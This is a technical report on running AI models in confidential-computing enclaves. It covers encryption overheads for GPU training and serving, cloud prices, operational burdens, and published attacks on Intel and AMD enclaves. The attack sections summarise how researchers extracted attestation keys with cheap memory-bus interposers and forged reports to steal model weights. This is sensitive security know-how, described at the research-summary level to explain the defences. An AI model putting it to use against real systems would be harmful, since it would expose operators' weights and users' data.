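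FP8 is a one-byte number format that normally speeds up arithmetic, but in Asad and Grunseid's measurements, FP8 steps took longer than two-byte steps even without protection. This doesn't fit their suggestion that protection slows FP8 more because exchanges make up a larger share of a shorter step. Slower large transfers cannot be the only cause either, because the 24% slowdown is more than the 19% by which encryption lengthens an all-reduce. Whatever the cause, their advice to train with two-byte numbers holds, since FP8 had no speed advantage in this test.

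### Why an earlier study found a 41-fold slowdown

Lee, Wang and colleagues found a much larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, first published in January 2025. With four GPU enclaves, training iterations took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. With eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and the worst case to 81.8 times.

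These figures come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported several encrypted GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary compute cores. On one H100, the emulation's running times were within about 1.3% of those in the real confidential mode for language models and within 13% to 16% for image models. Because this check used a single GPU, it did not cover the traffic between GPUs that caused the large slowdowns.

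The emulated design matches neither generation of hardware. Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits in the links. Compute cores are much worse at this work, particularly at calculating the tags that detect tampering, because each step of that calculation depends on the previous one.

The way the GPUs exchanged gradients multiplied the cost. Lee and colleagues used data parallelism with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbour. With n GPUs, the data goes around the ring in 2(n − 1) steps, and at each step a GPU encrypts and tags what it sends, then decrypts and checks what it receives. The total number of cryptographic operations per GPU is

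4 × (n − 1) × number of all-reduces

GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per iteration, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. The image model ResNet-50 needed five, or 60 operations, and its iterations took 3.29 times as long.

GPT-2 XL also did very little computation relative to this overhead. Limited memory restricted each GPU to one training example per iteration, but the GPUs still had to exchange up to 6 gigabytes of gradients. At the speeds measured on B200s, an all-reduce of 6 gigabytes takes 38 milliseconds with encryption and 32 without, so encryption with dedicated circuits would add only about 6 milliseconds.

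Lee and colleagues greatly reduced the slowdown by changing one setting in PyTorch, the software they used for training. PyTorch normally sends gradients in many pieces so that it can exchange some while it calculates others. Combining them into larger pieces cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9, while each transfer took only 1.6 times as long. Iterations with GPT-2 XL then took 3.03 times as long as without protection on four GPUs, and 1.62 times as long on two. Another method, which divides the weights among the GPUs and so sends less data, added only 21% to the iteration time on two GPUs.

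The 41-fold slowdown therefore can't be used to estimate the slowdown for training on Blackwell. The advice to send data in fewer, larger pieces probably still applies, because encryption makes small transfers between B200s about four times slower.

### Beyond one machine

Large clusters normally rely on GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network cards and GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid could not use it on their B200s because confidential mode blocks it. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible and does not include it among the features that a future release might add.

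Data sent to another machine therefore passes through the bounce buffers and virtual machines at both ends. Each GPU's connection to the processor carries about 10 gigabytes per second in this mode, while a 400-gigabit network card with direct access could carry up to 50 gigabytes per second.

This detour slows servers that run prefill and decode on separate machines. Operators separate them because prefill needs more arithmetic and decode needs more memory speed, and because a long prompt would otherwise delay other users' answers. According to *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), this arrangement has become the industry standard. The prefill machine has to send the decode machine the KV cache, the stored results that let the model refer back to earlier tokens. The paper gives a typical size of 256 megabytes. Sending it would take about 5 milliseconds with direct access. With the detour,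 it would take 26 milliseconds to leave the first GPU and 26 to enter the second, plus network time.

The delay would be longer for long conversations. If the company's model stores 0.33 megabytes per token, the KV cache for 32,000 tokens takes up about 10.5 gigabytes. The two protected copies would take about 2 seconds in total, compared with 0.2 seconds for a direct transfer.

Whether users notice the delay depends on the server program. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes two approaches. One of vLLM's connectors fetches the KV cache after prefill, so the whole transfer delays the answer. Mooncake, another serving system, sends each layer's results while prefill continues, which can hide the transfer. But Mooncake resends the full KV cache at every turn of a conversation, so an AI agent that takes many turns would repeat the slow transfer each time.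 Hiding the transfer may also be harder in confidential mode, because copies between the processor and GPU block other work. A simpler solution is to run prefill and decode on different GPUs of the same server, where NVLink could move the 10.5 gigabytes in about 21 milliseconds.

Training the largest models takes thousands of GPUs in many machines, so it cannot avoid the detour in this way. If the company trains its 70-billion-parameter model with data parallelism across many eight-GPU servers, the gradients fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each GPU handles an eighth of them, or 17.5 gigabytes. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends almost twice that amount, about 35 gigabytes, and receives as much. At 10 gigabytes per second, sending takes 3.5 seconds, and receiving takes another 3.5 if the two cannot overlap. With direct access, each would take 0.7 seconds. Software could overlap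 some of the transfers with computation, but a few extra seconds per step would slow training seriously if steps take about 14 seconds, as they did for the 41-billion-parameter model.

These are estimates based on measurements of single machines. Asad and Grunseid excluded transfers between machines from their tests, and Yin and Wang left them for future work. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the processor to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but they did not measure this either. TDISP could remove the detour if both the GPU and the network card supported it.

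NVIDIA's other approach is to enlarge the protected boundary. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, but gives no measurements. If the claim holds, an operator could run prefill and decode in one rack without using the slow path. A training run on thousands of GPUs would still need to send data between racks.

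## What protection costs in money and effort

A rented GPU costs the same per hour however many tokens it produces, so lost throughput makes every token more expensive:

cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Suppose a company rents an H100 machine on Azure for $6.98 an hour and gets 2,000 tokens per second from it without protection.

| Throughput lost | Millions of tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens | Increase in cost |
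|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.20 | $0.97 | – |
| 3% | 6.98 | $1.00 | 3.1% |
| 35% | 4.68 | $1.49 | 54% |

A service that keeps 100 GPUs busy without protection would need 104 GPUs with protection if its server software is patched, and 154 if it isn't. These figures assume losses close to those Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s. Renting the 50 extra GPUs would cost about $3.1 million a year, so patching the software is well worth an engineer's time.

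This calculation assumes that the GPUs are always busy. A company that uses a third of its only GPU's capacity can lose 35% of the throughput without paying for more hardware, although its users may wait longer.

### Current prices on the large clouds

The table compares on-demand list prices for machines with one H100 in November and December 2026, in each cloud's cheapest region.

| Machine | Ordinary, per hour | Confidential, per hour | Regions, ordinary | Regions, confidential |
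|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, H100 with 94 gigabytes | $6.98 | $6.98 | 28 | 4 |
| Google Cloud, H100 with 80 gigabytes | $10.98 | $12.08 | 19 | 3 |

Azure doesn't charge extra for its confidential GPU machine. CloudPrice lists the confidential machine (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*) and the ordinary one (*Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*) with the same price, number of processor cores and amount of memory. But the confidential machine is available in far fewer regions, lacks Azure's accelerated networking and handles 30,000 disk operations per second instead of 100,000. It also comes with only one GPU, while the ordinary machine is also sold in a larger size. With one-byte weights, the company's 70-billion-parameter model would fit on that GPU and leave 24 of its 94 gigabytes for users' data.

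Google charges extra for each virtual processor, gibibyte of memory and GPU in a confidential machine. It rents out the confidential machine with one H100 only as spot capacity, which Google can take back, or through flex-start, in which a job waits until a machine is free. The surcharge is $0.44 an hour for spot and $0.51 for flex-start. At the on-demand rates in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, the fees would add up to $1.10 an hour, or 10% of the ordinary price in CloudPrice's *a3-highgpu-1g*, but customers cannot get the confidential machine on demand.

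The effects of a surcharge and a slowdown on cost multiply. On Google's H100 machine, Wang and colleagues measured 1,459 tokens per second for Mistral-7B without protection and 1,239 with it. At the prices in the table, a million tokens would cost $2.09 without protection and $2.71 with it, an increase of 29%. The slowdown alone would raise the cost by 17.7%, the throughput gap that Wang and colleagues report.

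AWS also charges for confidential virtual machines, which it offers on AMD processors. For SEV-SNP on shared hardware, it adds a fee of 10% of the instance's on-demand price, even if the customer pays less for the instance. On a spot instance at 70% off, the fee would add a third to the instance's price.

Protected storage costs little by comparison. Google's fee for disk space in confidential mode comes to about $2 a month for the 140 gigabytes of weights.

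### When a processor enclave is cheaper than a GPU

A company with a small model may not need a confidential GPU. In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of running Llama 2 7B on a 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580 under Intel TDX and on a confidential H100. Prompts and answers were 128 tokens each. They calculated the Xeon's cost from the speeds they measured and Google's spot prices, varying the number of cores.

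With a batch of one, the confidential GPU cost up to 100% more per token than the processor. The processor's advantage shrank as the batch grew and had disappeared at a batch of 128. Longer prompts also favored the GPU. With a batch of four, doubling the prompt length turned the processor's cost advantage of 86% into a disadvantage of 10%. Large batches and long prompts need a lot of arithmetic, which a GPU handles far better. With small batches and short prompts, the customer still pays for the GPU's full arithmetic capacity, though most of it goes unused.

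The processor is therefore cheaper mainly for services with too little traffic to fill a batch. The comparison may also be out of date, because the H100 was the only confidential GPU Chrapek and colleagues could rent at the time. Google now offers confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000 in preview. The ordinary version costs $2.25 an hour with flex-start, about a fifth of the H100 machine's on-demand price, though part of that difference is the flex-start discount. Google's price list does not yet include a confidential surcharge for this GPU.

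Protection slowed CPUs about as much as it slowed the H100 when the model ran on a single CPU. Compared with a machine without virtualisation, SGX reduced performance by 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5% to 10.7%. An ordinary virtual machine reduced it by 1.8% to 5.4%, so a good part of TDX's loss came from virtualisation. Using TDX to protect a complete document-search system, including its database, reduced its performance by 6% to 7%.

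The loss was much larger when a model was spread over two processors. TDX then lost 12% to 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. The processors encrypt the traffic between them, but Chrapek and colleagues attribute most of SGX's overhead to poor placement of data. A processor reads its own memory faster than the other processor's, and the enclave software did not follow instructions about which memory to use. For the same reason, a setting intended to speed up machine learning by dividing one processor's memory into several zones increased the overhead from about 5% to 42%.

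Memory speed also limits model size. Chrapek and colleagues consider 200 milliseconds per word, about reading speed, the slowest acceptable rate. Llama 2 70B was slower than that on two processors. The 16 memory modules in the smaller of their two servers deliver at most about 614 gigabytes per second, so reading the model's 140 gigabytes of weights takes at least 228 milliseconds per token. A 13-billion-parameter model on one processor needs at least 85 milliseconds.

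A processor enclave is practical for models of up to about 13 billion parameters, or perhaps twice that with one-byte weights, at roughly 10 to 20 tokens per second for a single user. A larger mixture-of-experts model might also be fast enough, because it reads fewer weights per token, but Chrapek and colleagues did not test one. The processor should have AMX, Intel's built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic, which made the model several times faster with large batches. Intel's own software library was about twice as fast as the widely used Hugging Face software.

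### Staff time and the first deployment

Benchmarks don't measure the work of setting up and running an enclave, which depends little on the number of GPUs. If that work takes up one engineer at $200,000 a year, it costs more than three times the annual rent of one H100 on Azure (about $61,000), but only 3% of the rent for 100. Staff time can therefore cost a small company much more than the slowdown. The company may be better off buying from a specialist such as Tinfoil or Phala, provided it can check the enclave's attestation itself.

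The work starts with moving the software. Google Cloud cannot convert an existing virtual machine into a confidential one, so the customer must create a new one. Google officially supports only two families of operating-system images for each type of confidential GPU machine. A 2026 Microsoft guide divides the move to Azure's confidential machines into nine phases and requires a virtual TPM, secure boot, premium disks and a managed hardware security module (a rented device that stores keys). The customer must also write a policy that releases the disk keys only after attestation.

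The amount of setup work depends on the choice of enclave. Chrapek and colleagues ran their software in SGX using Gramine, a small operating-system layer that lets existing programs run in an enclave. They had to write a file specifying the enclave's size, number of threads and trusted files. Gramine does not fully support every request a program can make to the operating system, which can slow complex programs considerably. TDX was much easier because it runs ordinary Linux, but the customer has to set up disk encryption separately.

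A machine can run well without being secure. Wang and colleagues left secure boot off during their benchmark, so they did not claim that their configuration was secure. An operator has to check every security setting before using real data, and then build and audit an image that others can reproduce.

### Every update needs a new approval

On an ordinary server, the operator can install a security patch and restart the machine. In an enclave, the patch usually changes the measurement, so the operator has to rebuild the image, have the other parties reproduce it, publish the new measurement and add it to the key service's policy before restarting any machines. Once all the machines run the new version, the operator has to withdraw the old measurement.

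Google warns that TDX machines may run slowly if their Linux kernel lacks certain patches that change how idle processors wait. Installing these patches changes the kernel's measurement, so even this performance fix requires the customer to get a new reference value.

Cloud providers also make changes that can affect customers' machines. Google announced that its SEV-SNP machines might start more slowly and perform differently between August and November 2026 because of kernel and security updates. If a provider updates start-up firmware that the measurement covers, a customer's machines may fail attestation even though the customer has changed nothing. Customers should ask how the provider announces new firmware and publishes its measurements, and test new versions on a few machines first.

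### Finding faults without the usual tools

When a Linux kernel crashes, engineers normally examine a copy of its memory. Google's SEV-SNP and TDX machines do not support kdump, the tool that saves this copy, and Google tells customers to use the console logs instead. The host can read these logs, so developers must keep prompts and keys out of them. Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* (about 2024) also lists start-up screenshots as unavailable.

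Confidential mode disables kernel profiling on the GPU. Engineers can reproduce a performance problem on an unprotected machine with artificial prompts, but problems caused by confidential mode itself may not appear there. An operator therefore needs a separate confidential test machine, with no real data or keys, where engineers can turn on debugging functions. A second H100 machine on Azure would cost about $5,100 a month if it ran all the time.

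Some problems come from the enclave's restrictions. A program can check which features the processor has and choose its fastest code accordingly. Under TDX, this check may return incomplete results, and Google warns that this can slow programs that depend on it.

### Maintenance and moving a running machine

Cloud providers often use live migration to move a running virtual machine to another server so that they can repair or update the first. This is harder with an enclave, because the host must transfer memory that it cannot read. According to Google Cloud, most of its confidential machines have to stop for maintenance and restart afterwards. Customers get seven days' notice for C3 machines with TDX and one hour for machines with SEV-SNP, but none for C2D machines with the older SEV. Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026 that live migration had become generally available for confidential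 C3D machines, which use AMD's SEV.

On AWS, the customer has to stop or restart an SEV-SNP instance to move it to a new host. Azure's confidential machines have often needed full restarts for critical patches, as Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* explains. Microsoft's new migration feature verifies that the destination is a suitable attested host, then sends the encrypted memory while the machine keeps running. It pauses the machine briefly at the end to transfer the last changes.

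About 20 engineers at Intel Israel built this feature on TDX, according to *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud* (Schwiger, 2026). Microsoft still presented it as a future feature at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) on 23 June. It would not directly help customers who use Azure's confidential H100s, because those machines have AMD processors.

The lack of live migration adds less to the cost of confidential GPU servers than it seems, because ordinary GPU machines usually have to stop for maintenance too. But a confidential machine takes longer to return to service. Google warns that confidential machines with a lot of memory start slowly and that TDX machines also take longer to shut down. After starting, the server has to pass attestation, obtain its key and copy the weights through the encrypted link.

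Replacing a lost machine may be harder still, because Google does not accept reservations for its confidential H100s. An operator who cannot tolerate an outage has to keep a spare machine running. For a service with two machines, a spare adds 50% to the hardware bill, which is more than confidential mode usually adds.

### When attestation fails

A failed attestation check can stop a service even if nobody has attacked it. On Azure, a confidential machine does not start if the platform lacks a critical security setting. The check can also fail because of a new firmware version, an expired certificate or an outage at the verifier. The operator then has to find the cause without logging in to the machine, because it never started.

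If an operator releases the key without attestation in an emergency, an attacker could use the same exception to steal the weights. It is safer to keep several machines on the previous approved version during an update and to arrange a second verifier in advance. The operator can then move traffic back to the old machines while engineers investigate the new ones. If the old version has a serious security flaw, however, the operator has to choose between an outage and running software that an attacker could exploit.

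The operator also needs a way to recover the keys. Microsoft's migration guide requires purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently deleting a key before a waiting period ends. Backups need separate planning, because *About Azure confidential VMs* lists Azure's standard backup and disaster-recovery services as unsupported. Microsoft may have added support since, but an operator should test restoring a complete machine before relying on either service. The test should include attestation and key release, because a backup of an encrypted disk is useless if the new machine cannot get the key.

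## How enclave hardware has been attacked

An enclave is worth its cost only if attackers cannot break the hardware, and researchers have broken it many times. Their attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must control. Some need only software on the host. Others need physical access to the server to tap the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a machine or its firmware before the customer uses it. Chip makers usually patch flaws that host software can exploit. They decline to fix attacks on the memory bus, although these attacks can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, using equipment that now costs under $1,000.

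### Attacks from software on the host

An attacker with root on the host cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory, but still controls the hypervisor, which decides when the virtual machine runs and delivers its interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews how researchers have used these powers to attack AMD's SEV-SNP. In the Heckler and WeSee attacks of 2024, a malicious hypervisor injects interrupts and exploits the way the guest kernel handles them to interfere with programs inside the enclave.

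BadAML (2025) attacks a virtual machine through the tables that the host uses to describe the hardware at start-up. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest kernel runs with access to private memory. The usual measurement does not cover the tables, so the attestation report looks normal. Intel's start-up firmware for TDX does measure them if the operator configures it correctly. However, Google publishes no signed reference values for them, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

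A side-channel attack only requires the host to observe the enclave. The hypervisor can interrupt an AMD virtual machine after every instruction, read the processor's performance counters, or watch how the ciphertext in memory changes. CipherSteal (2025) used these changes to steal the input data of neural networks. AMD's recent processors hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor and give each virtual machine its own view of the counters. On Intel processors, the host can use the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip, to learn which 64-byte pieces of data a program uses. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) acknowledges that one of its security features makes this side channel more precise. Programmers can counter it by writing programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. If the model runs on a GPU, the processor's side channels expose mainly the server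 program, but that program handles the prompts and the keys.

Other attacks exploit bugs in the processor's firmware or its microcode, the built-in instructions that control how it executes programs. CacheWarp (2024) let the host undo a virtual machine's recent writes to memory, and StackWarp (2026) let it corrupt a virtual machine's data or redirect its program. EntrySign (2025) defeated AMD's check on microcode updates, so attackers could load their own. RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026) interfered with how the processor sets up its protections at start-up. AMD fixed such flaws with updates that raise the version numbers in attestation reports.

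Intel's firmware needs the same scrutiny. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint review by Google and Intel in 2025 of the changes to TDX since its first version, mainly live migration. In its annual security report, Intel (2026) counts 77% more reported flaws in AMD's confidential-computing firmware than in its own from 2023 to 2025. Intel competes with AMD, however, and the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people looked for them.

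### A software attack that updates cannot repair

AMD's updates protect customers only if an attacker cannot make a vulnerable machine look patched. AMD derives each chip's signing key from a fused secret and the firmware versions, so an attacker who breaks old firmware should learn only the old keys. Shen and Qin defeated this safeguard on EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, by extracting the fused secret using only software. Anyone who has the secret can compute the chip's signing key for every firmware version and forge reports that appear to come from a fully patched machine.

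The attack combines two flaws. The first step, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a mistake in how it decrypts old firmware. AMD disclosed the mistake in 2021, but the faulty code is built into the chip and cannot be replaced. The second step, BadFuse, works because the chip stops software from reading the fused secret but not from writing to the fuses that hold it. The attacker needs control of the host and must be able to replace the firmware on the motherboard. Servers often allow this through their remote-management controller, without anyone opening the case.

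AMD published a notice about MilanLaunchy in May 2026. It responded to BadFuse by saying that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a known flaw. This answer is unconvincing because customers could tolerate the known flaw when attestation reports revealed old firmware, and BadFuse lets an attacker falsify that information. The attack also falls within AMD's threat model, which treats the hypervisor and the host's firmware as malicious.

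A cautious customer can refuse all reports from Milan chips. Requiring the alternative signing key that AMD issues to cloud providers would not be enough, because the chip receives that key protected by the key that Shen and Qin can forge.

### Why server memory encryption leaves an opening

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. In Intel's version, each 16-byte block of ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data:

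ciphertext = AES-XTS(key; address, data)

AES-XTS is a standard way to encrypt storage with the AES cipher. It doesn't use a version number that changes with each write, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who watches the memory bus can see when a value repeats at an address. If they can work out which values some ciphertexts represent, they can build a dictionary and use it to identify later ones without learning the key. This works best when a program chooses from a small set of values, as many cryptographic programs do.

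The encryption also has no freshness check, so a device on the memory bus can replay old ciphertext. AMD's ownership table blocks such attacks only when they come from the hypervisor.

Intel's early SGX processors for personal computers had neither weakness, because they used version numbers, integrity tags and a tree of hashes. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why the server version dropped this protection. Customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves, which takes far more memory. Each extra level lets the tree protect eight times as much memory, but the processor may have to read every level whenever it fetches data.

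*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change raised the memory limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. That is about 2,000 times as much, so the tree would have needed four more levels. Version numbers and integrity tags of the size SGX used would also have taken up about 220 gigabytes for each terabyte of data. Intel decided this was too slow and too expensive. It kept the protections against software by marking enclave data in memory and checking at start-up that no two addresses point to the same memory location.

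Intel has since restored part of the old protection. An optional integrity mode stores a tag of about 28 bits with each 64 bytes of data, in space otherwise used for error correction. This adds no memory traffic but weakens error correction. The mode detects many changes to the data, but it does not stop replay attacks or keep an observer from building a dictionary. In its April 2026 paper, Intel still rates its protection against physical attackers as "partial" for confidentiality and absent for replay, even with the integrity mode on.

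### The physical attacks of 2024 and 2025

Attacks on the memory bus used to be expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues spied on the addresses that an SGX processor requested, which memory encryption does not hide, and inferred a program's secrets from their pattern. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for the equipment, but four later attacks were far cheaper.

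| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory | Firmware fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
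| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The last three attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket.

BadRAM and Battering RAM both rely on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The processor protects one address, and the attacker uses the other. BadRAM creates the alias before the machine starts by making a memory module misreport its size, which software alone can sometimes do. Intel and AMD responded with checks at start-up. Battering RAM evades these checks because its interposer behaves normally during start-up and creates the alias later. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, reports that the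 attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel says its integrity mode gives additional protection against this attack, but only its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer that mode. SecurityWeek gives the equipment costs for both attacks.

WireTap and TEE.fail build dictionaries of ciphertext by reading from the memory bus. Because they only read, integrity checks cannot detect them. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap to extract the key that signs SGX's attestation reports. The same group then extended the method to DDR5, and so to TDX, with TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. The Ritual employee's essay puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, compared with up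 to 45 for WireTap.

TEE.fail also defeated ciphertext hiding on AMD's latest Zen 5 processors, because that feature hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the bus. The researchers took keys belonging to a program inside an AMD virtual machine, not the chip's own attestation key. The attack therefore exposes the secrets of the machine under attack but does not by itself allow forged attestation reports. Intel's attestation software, by contrast, keeps its key in main memory, where the researchers could attack it.

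Neither company can fix the weakness with an update. Intel has told the researchers that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works, so the affected processors will stay vulnerable.

### How one stolen key harms users of other machines

A verifier normally checks that a report comes from a genuine, up-to-date Intel machine with approved software, but not which machine it is. An attacker can therefore buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign false reports about any computer. Chuang and colleagues signed reports for software that ran outside any enclave. According to the essay, they gave one report nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

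Suppose the company with the 70-billion-parameter model keeps its servers in a well-guarded data centre. An attacker copies the encrypted weights from cloud storage, then uses an ordinary computer to send the company's key service a forged report containing the approved measurement and the attacker's own public key. The report passes the key service's checks, so the service returns the data key, and the attacker decrypts all 140 gigabytes. The guards can't prevent this because the attacker never touches the company's servers. The attacker could also redirect users' prompts to a false enclave and use a forged report to deceive them.

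A successful attack on one enclave also does more damage when other machines share its secrets. Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data confidential, gives all its nodes one master key. Chuang and colleagues got that key by attacking a single node's enclave, without using the stolen attestation key. The company's data key is a similar secret, because every server that runs the model needs it.

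The same weakness undermines NVIDIA's attestation, although TEE.fail did not extract a key from a GPU. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU, and only the processor's report proves that this check happens, so an attacker who forges that report can skip it. Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, Phala's software for running programs under TDX, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

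A forger who has a processor's attestation key can put the hash of any GPU's report in a forged TDX report, so the hash does not prove that the GPU is connected to that processor. The GPU would have to supply its own evidence of which processor it is connected to. Until it does, users can trust a confidential GPU only if the processor's attestation key is secure.

### Tampering before the customer arrives

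Shen and Qin warn that MilanLaunchy could be used in a supply-chain attack, where the attacker needs access to a machine only once, perhaps as its previous owner or installer. The attacker could plant code in the firmware of a Milan server, or of a workstation with a Threadripper PRO 5000 processor, and the machine would still start normally. The danger is greatest for buyers who never check attestation. AMD advises owners to overwrite the firmware with an official copy.

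Someone could also extract a server's attestation key and then sell the server. The machine would work normally for its new owner, but the seller could still use the key to sign attestation reports that appear to come from it. Intel lets owners reset a platform so that it generates new keys, but buyers have to know to do this, and verifiers have to stop accepting the old identity.

The manufacturer is the most powerful link in the supply chain. In an essay, the Ritual employee suggests that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of their chips and that a government could demand them, but calls this speculative. Johnson and colleagues document part of this for Intel, which they say stores a copy of the root key from which it derives each processor's attestation identity. For servers with several processors, Intel's registration service receives the equivalent key. Anyone who obtained these copies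 could impersonate Intel machines without an interposer, but could not use them to decrypt the machines' memory.

### The dispute over scope

After the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities" and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel extended this position to its newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". NVIDIA also treats sophisticated physical attacks on its GPUs as out of scope.

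The makers have a good case. Four years before these attacks, Intel published the limits of its memory encryption and its reasons for them. An enclave limited to 512 megabytes could not hold a modern language model. Most customers rent machines in guarded buildings, where a stolen administrator login is a much more likely threat than an interposer. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines, goes further and rejects the idea of removing the host from the trust boundary. In a comment quoted in the essay, Glaze describes the purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

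Critics reply that customers buy enclaves to be safe from whoever holds the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. If the operator can defeat the enclave with $1,000 of equipment, that separation depends on the operator's honesty. The makers also promise more in their publicity than their threat models cover. In February 2026, months after TEE.fail, Valamehr wrote for Intel in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that TDX aims to protect workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". Data-centre insiders include the technicians who replace memory modules. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises the "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" of companies that use enclaves.

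The makers did document the exclusion, but their publicity hides it, as the critics say. The "malicious insiders" it mentions are only those with software access. Protection against them is still valuable to a company that rents from a large cloud provider, but it is inadequate for one that rents GPUs from strangers on a decentralised marketplace, where each operator has unlimited time alone with the machine.

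### Which defence stops which attacker

Guarded data centres keep outsiders away from the machines and make it risky for employees to attach an interposer, but they cannot stop the provider itself or an employee who gets enough time alone with a server. The essay also warns of secret government orders, and counts more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023. But these letters demand records, so forcing a provider to tamper with its servers would probably require a different legal power. Guards also don't help against a key stolen elsewhere, unless the customer can verify that an attestation report comes from a machine inside the building.

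The customer can make that check with a hardware inventory, accepting reports only from processors on a list of known chips. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of the machines sign a certificate for each processor's permanent identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server fails the check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier. The method works with Intel's, AMD's and Arm's enclaves, although Sakurai could test Arm's only in emulation.

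An inventory does not stop someone who attacks a listed machine, and Sakurai explicitly excludes this case. It also fails if someone extracted a machine's key before the machine was listed. Apple keeps its own inventory of all the Google Cloud hardware in Private Cloud Compute, in a public ledger from which nobody can delete entries. The ledger makes it hard to add an extra machine to the service unnoticed, but it cannot reveal an interposer on a listed machine.

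Proof of location lets the data centre's operator vouch for the machine. It stops the same outsider that an inventory would, but customers don't each have to keep a list. The available methods differ in who can use them and what else the customer has to trust.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's signing key for cloud providers | The cloud provider, through AMD | Only for SEV-SNP, and in practice only for cloud providers |
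| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Whoever owns the machine | Only for SGX and TDX |
| Evidence from a TPM, as Rezabek and colleagues propose | The cloud provider | Adds the TPM's own flaws |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses from several organisations | People have to verify each machine |

Sakurai also objects that the TPM method takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a server that attests itself once before loading a model, so the TPM's own flaws are the better objection.

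Cloud providers have been slow to adopt such proofs. According to the essay, Azure signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine runs in its cloud, but in early 2026 Google had no equivalent for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. The essay reports that a home computer running Google's published firmware could produce a TDX report that appeared to come from Google. Intel's endorsements would let Google close this gap. The essay described Intel's tools for them as unfinished, but by September 2026 Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping them.

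A second, independent root of trust protects against the failure of one manufacturer. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would then also have to forge evidence from another company's chip, such as Google's Titan. This is the strongest defence against a single extracted key, and it also helps if one manufacturer loses its root keys or is forced to hand them over. It is weaker against someone who can open the server, because the secrets in its memory are exposed regardless of how many chips attest to it. Apple therefore also restricts access to the host and makes its software public.

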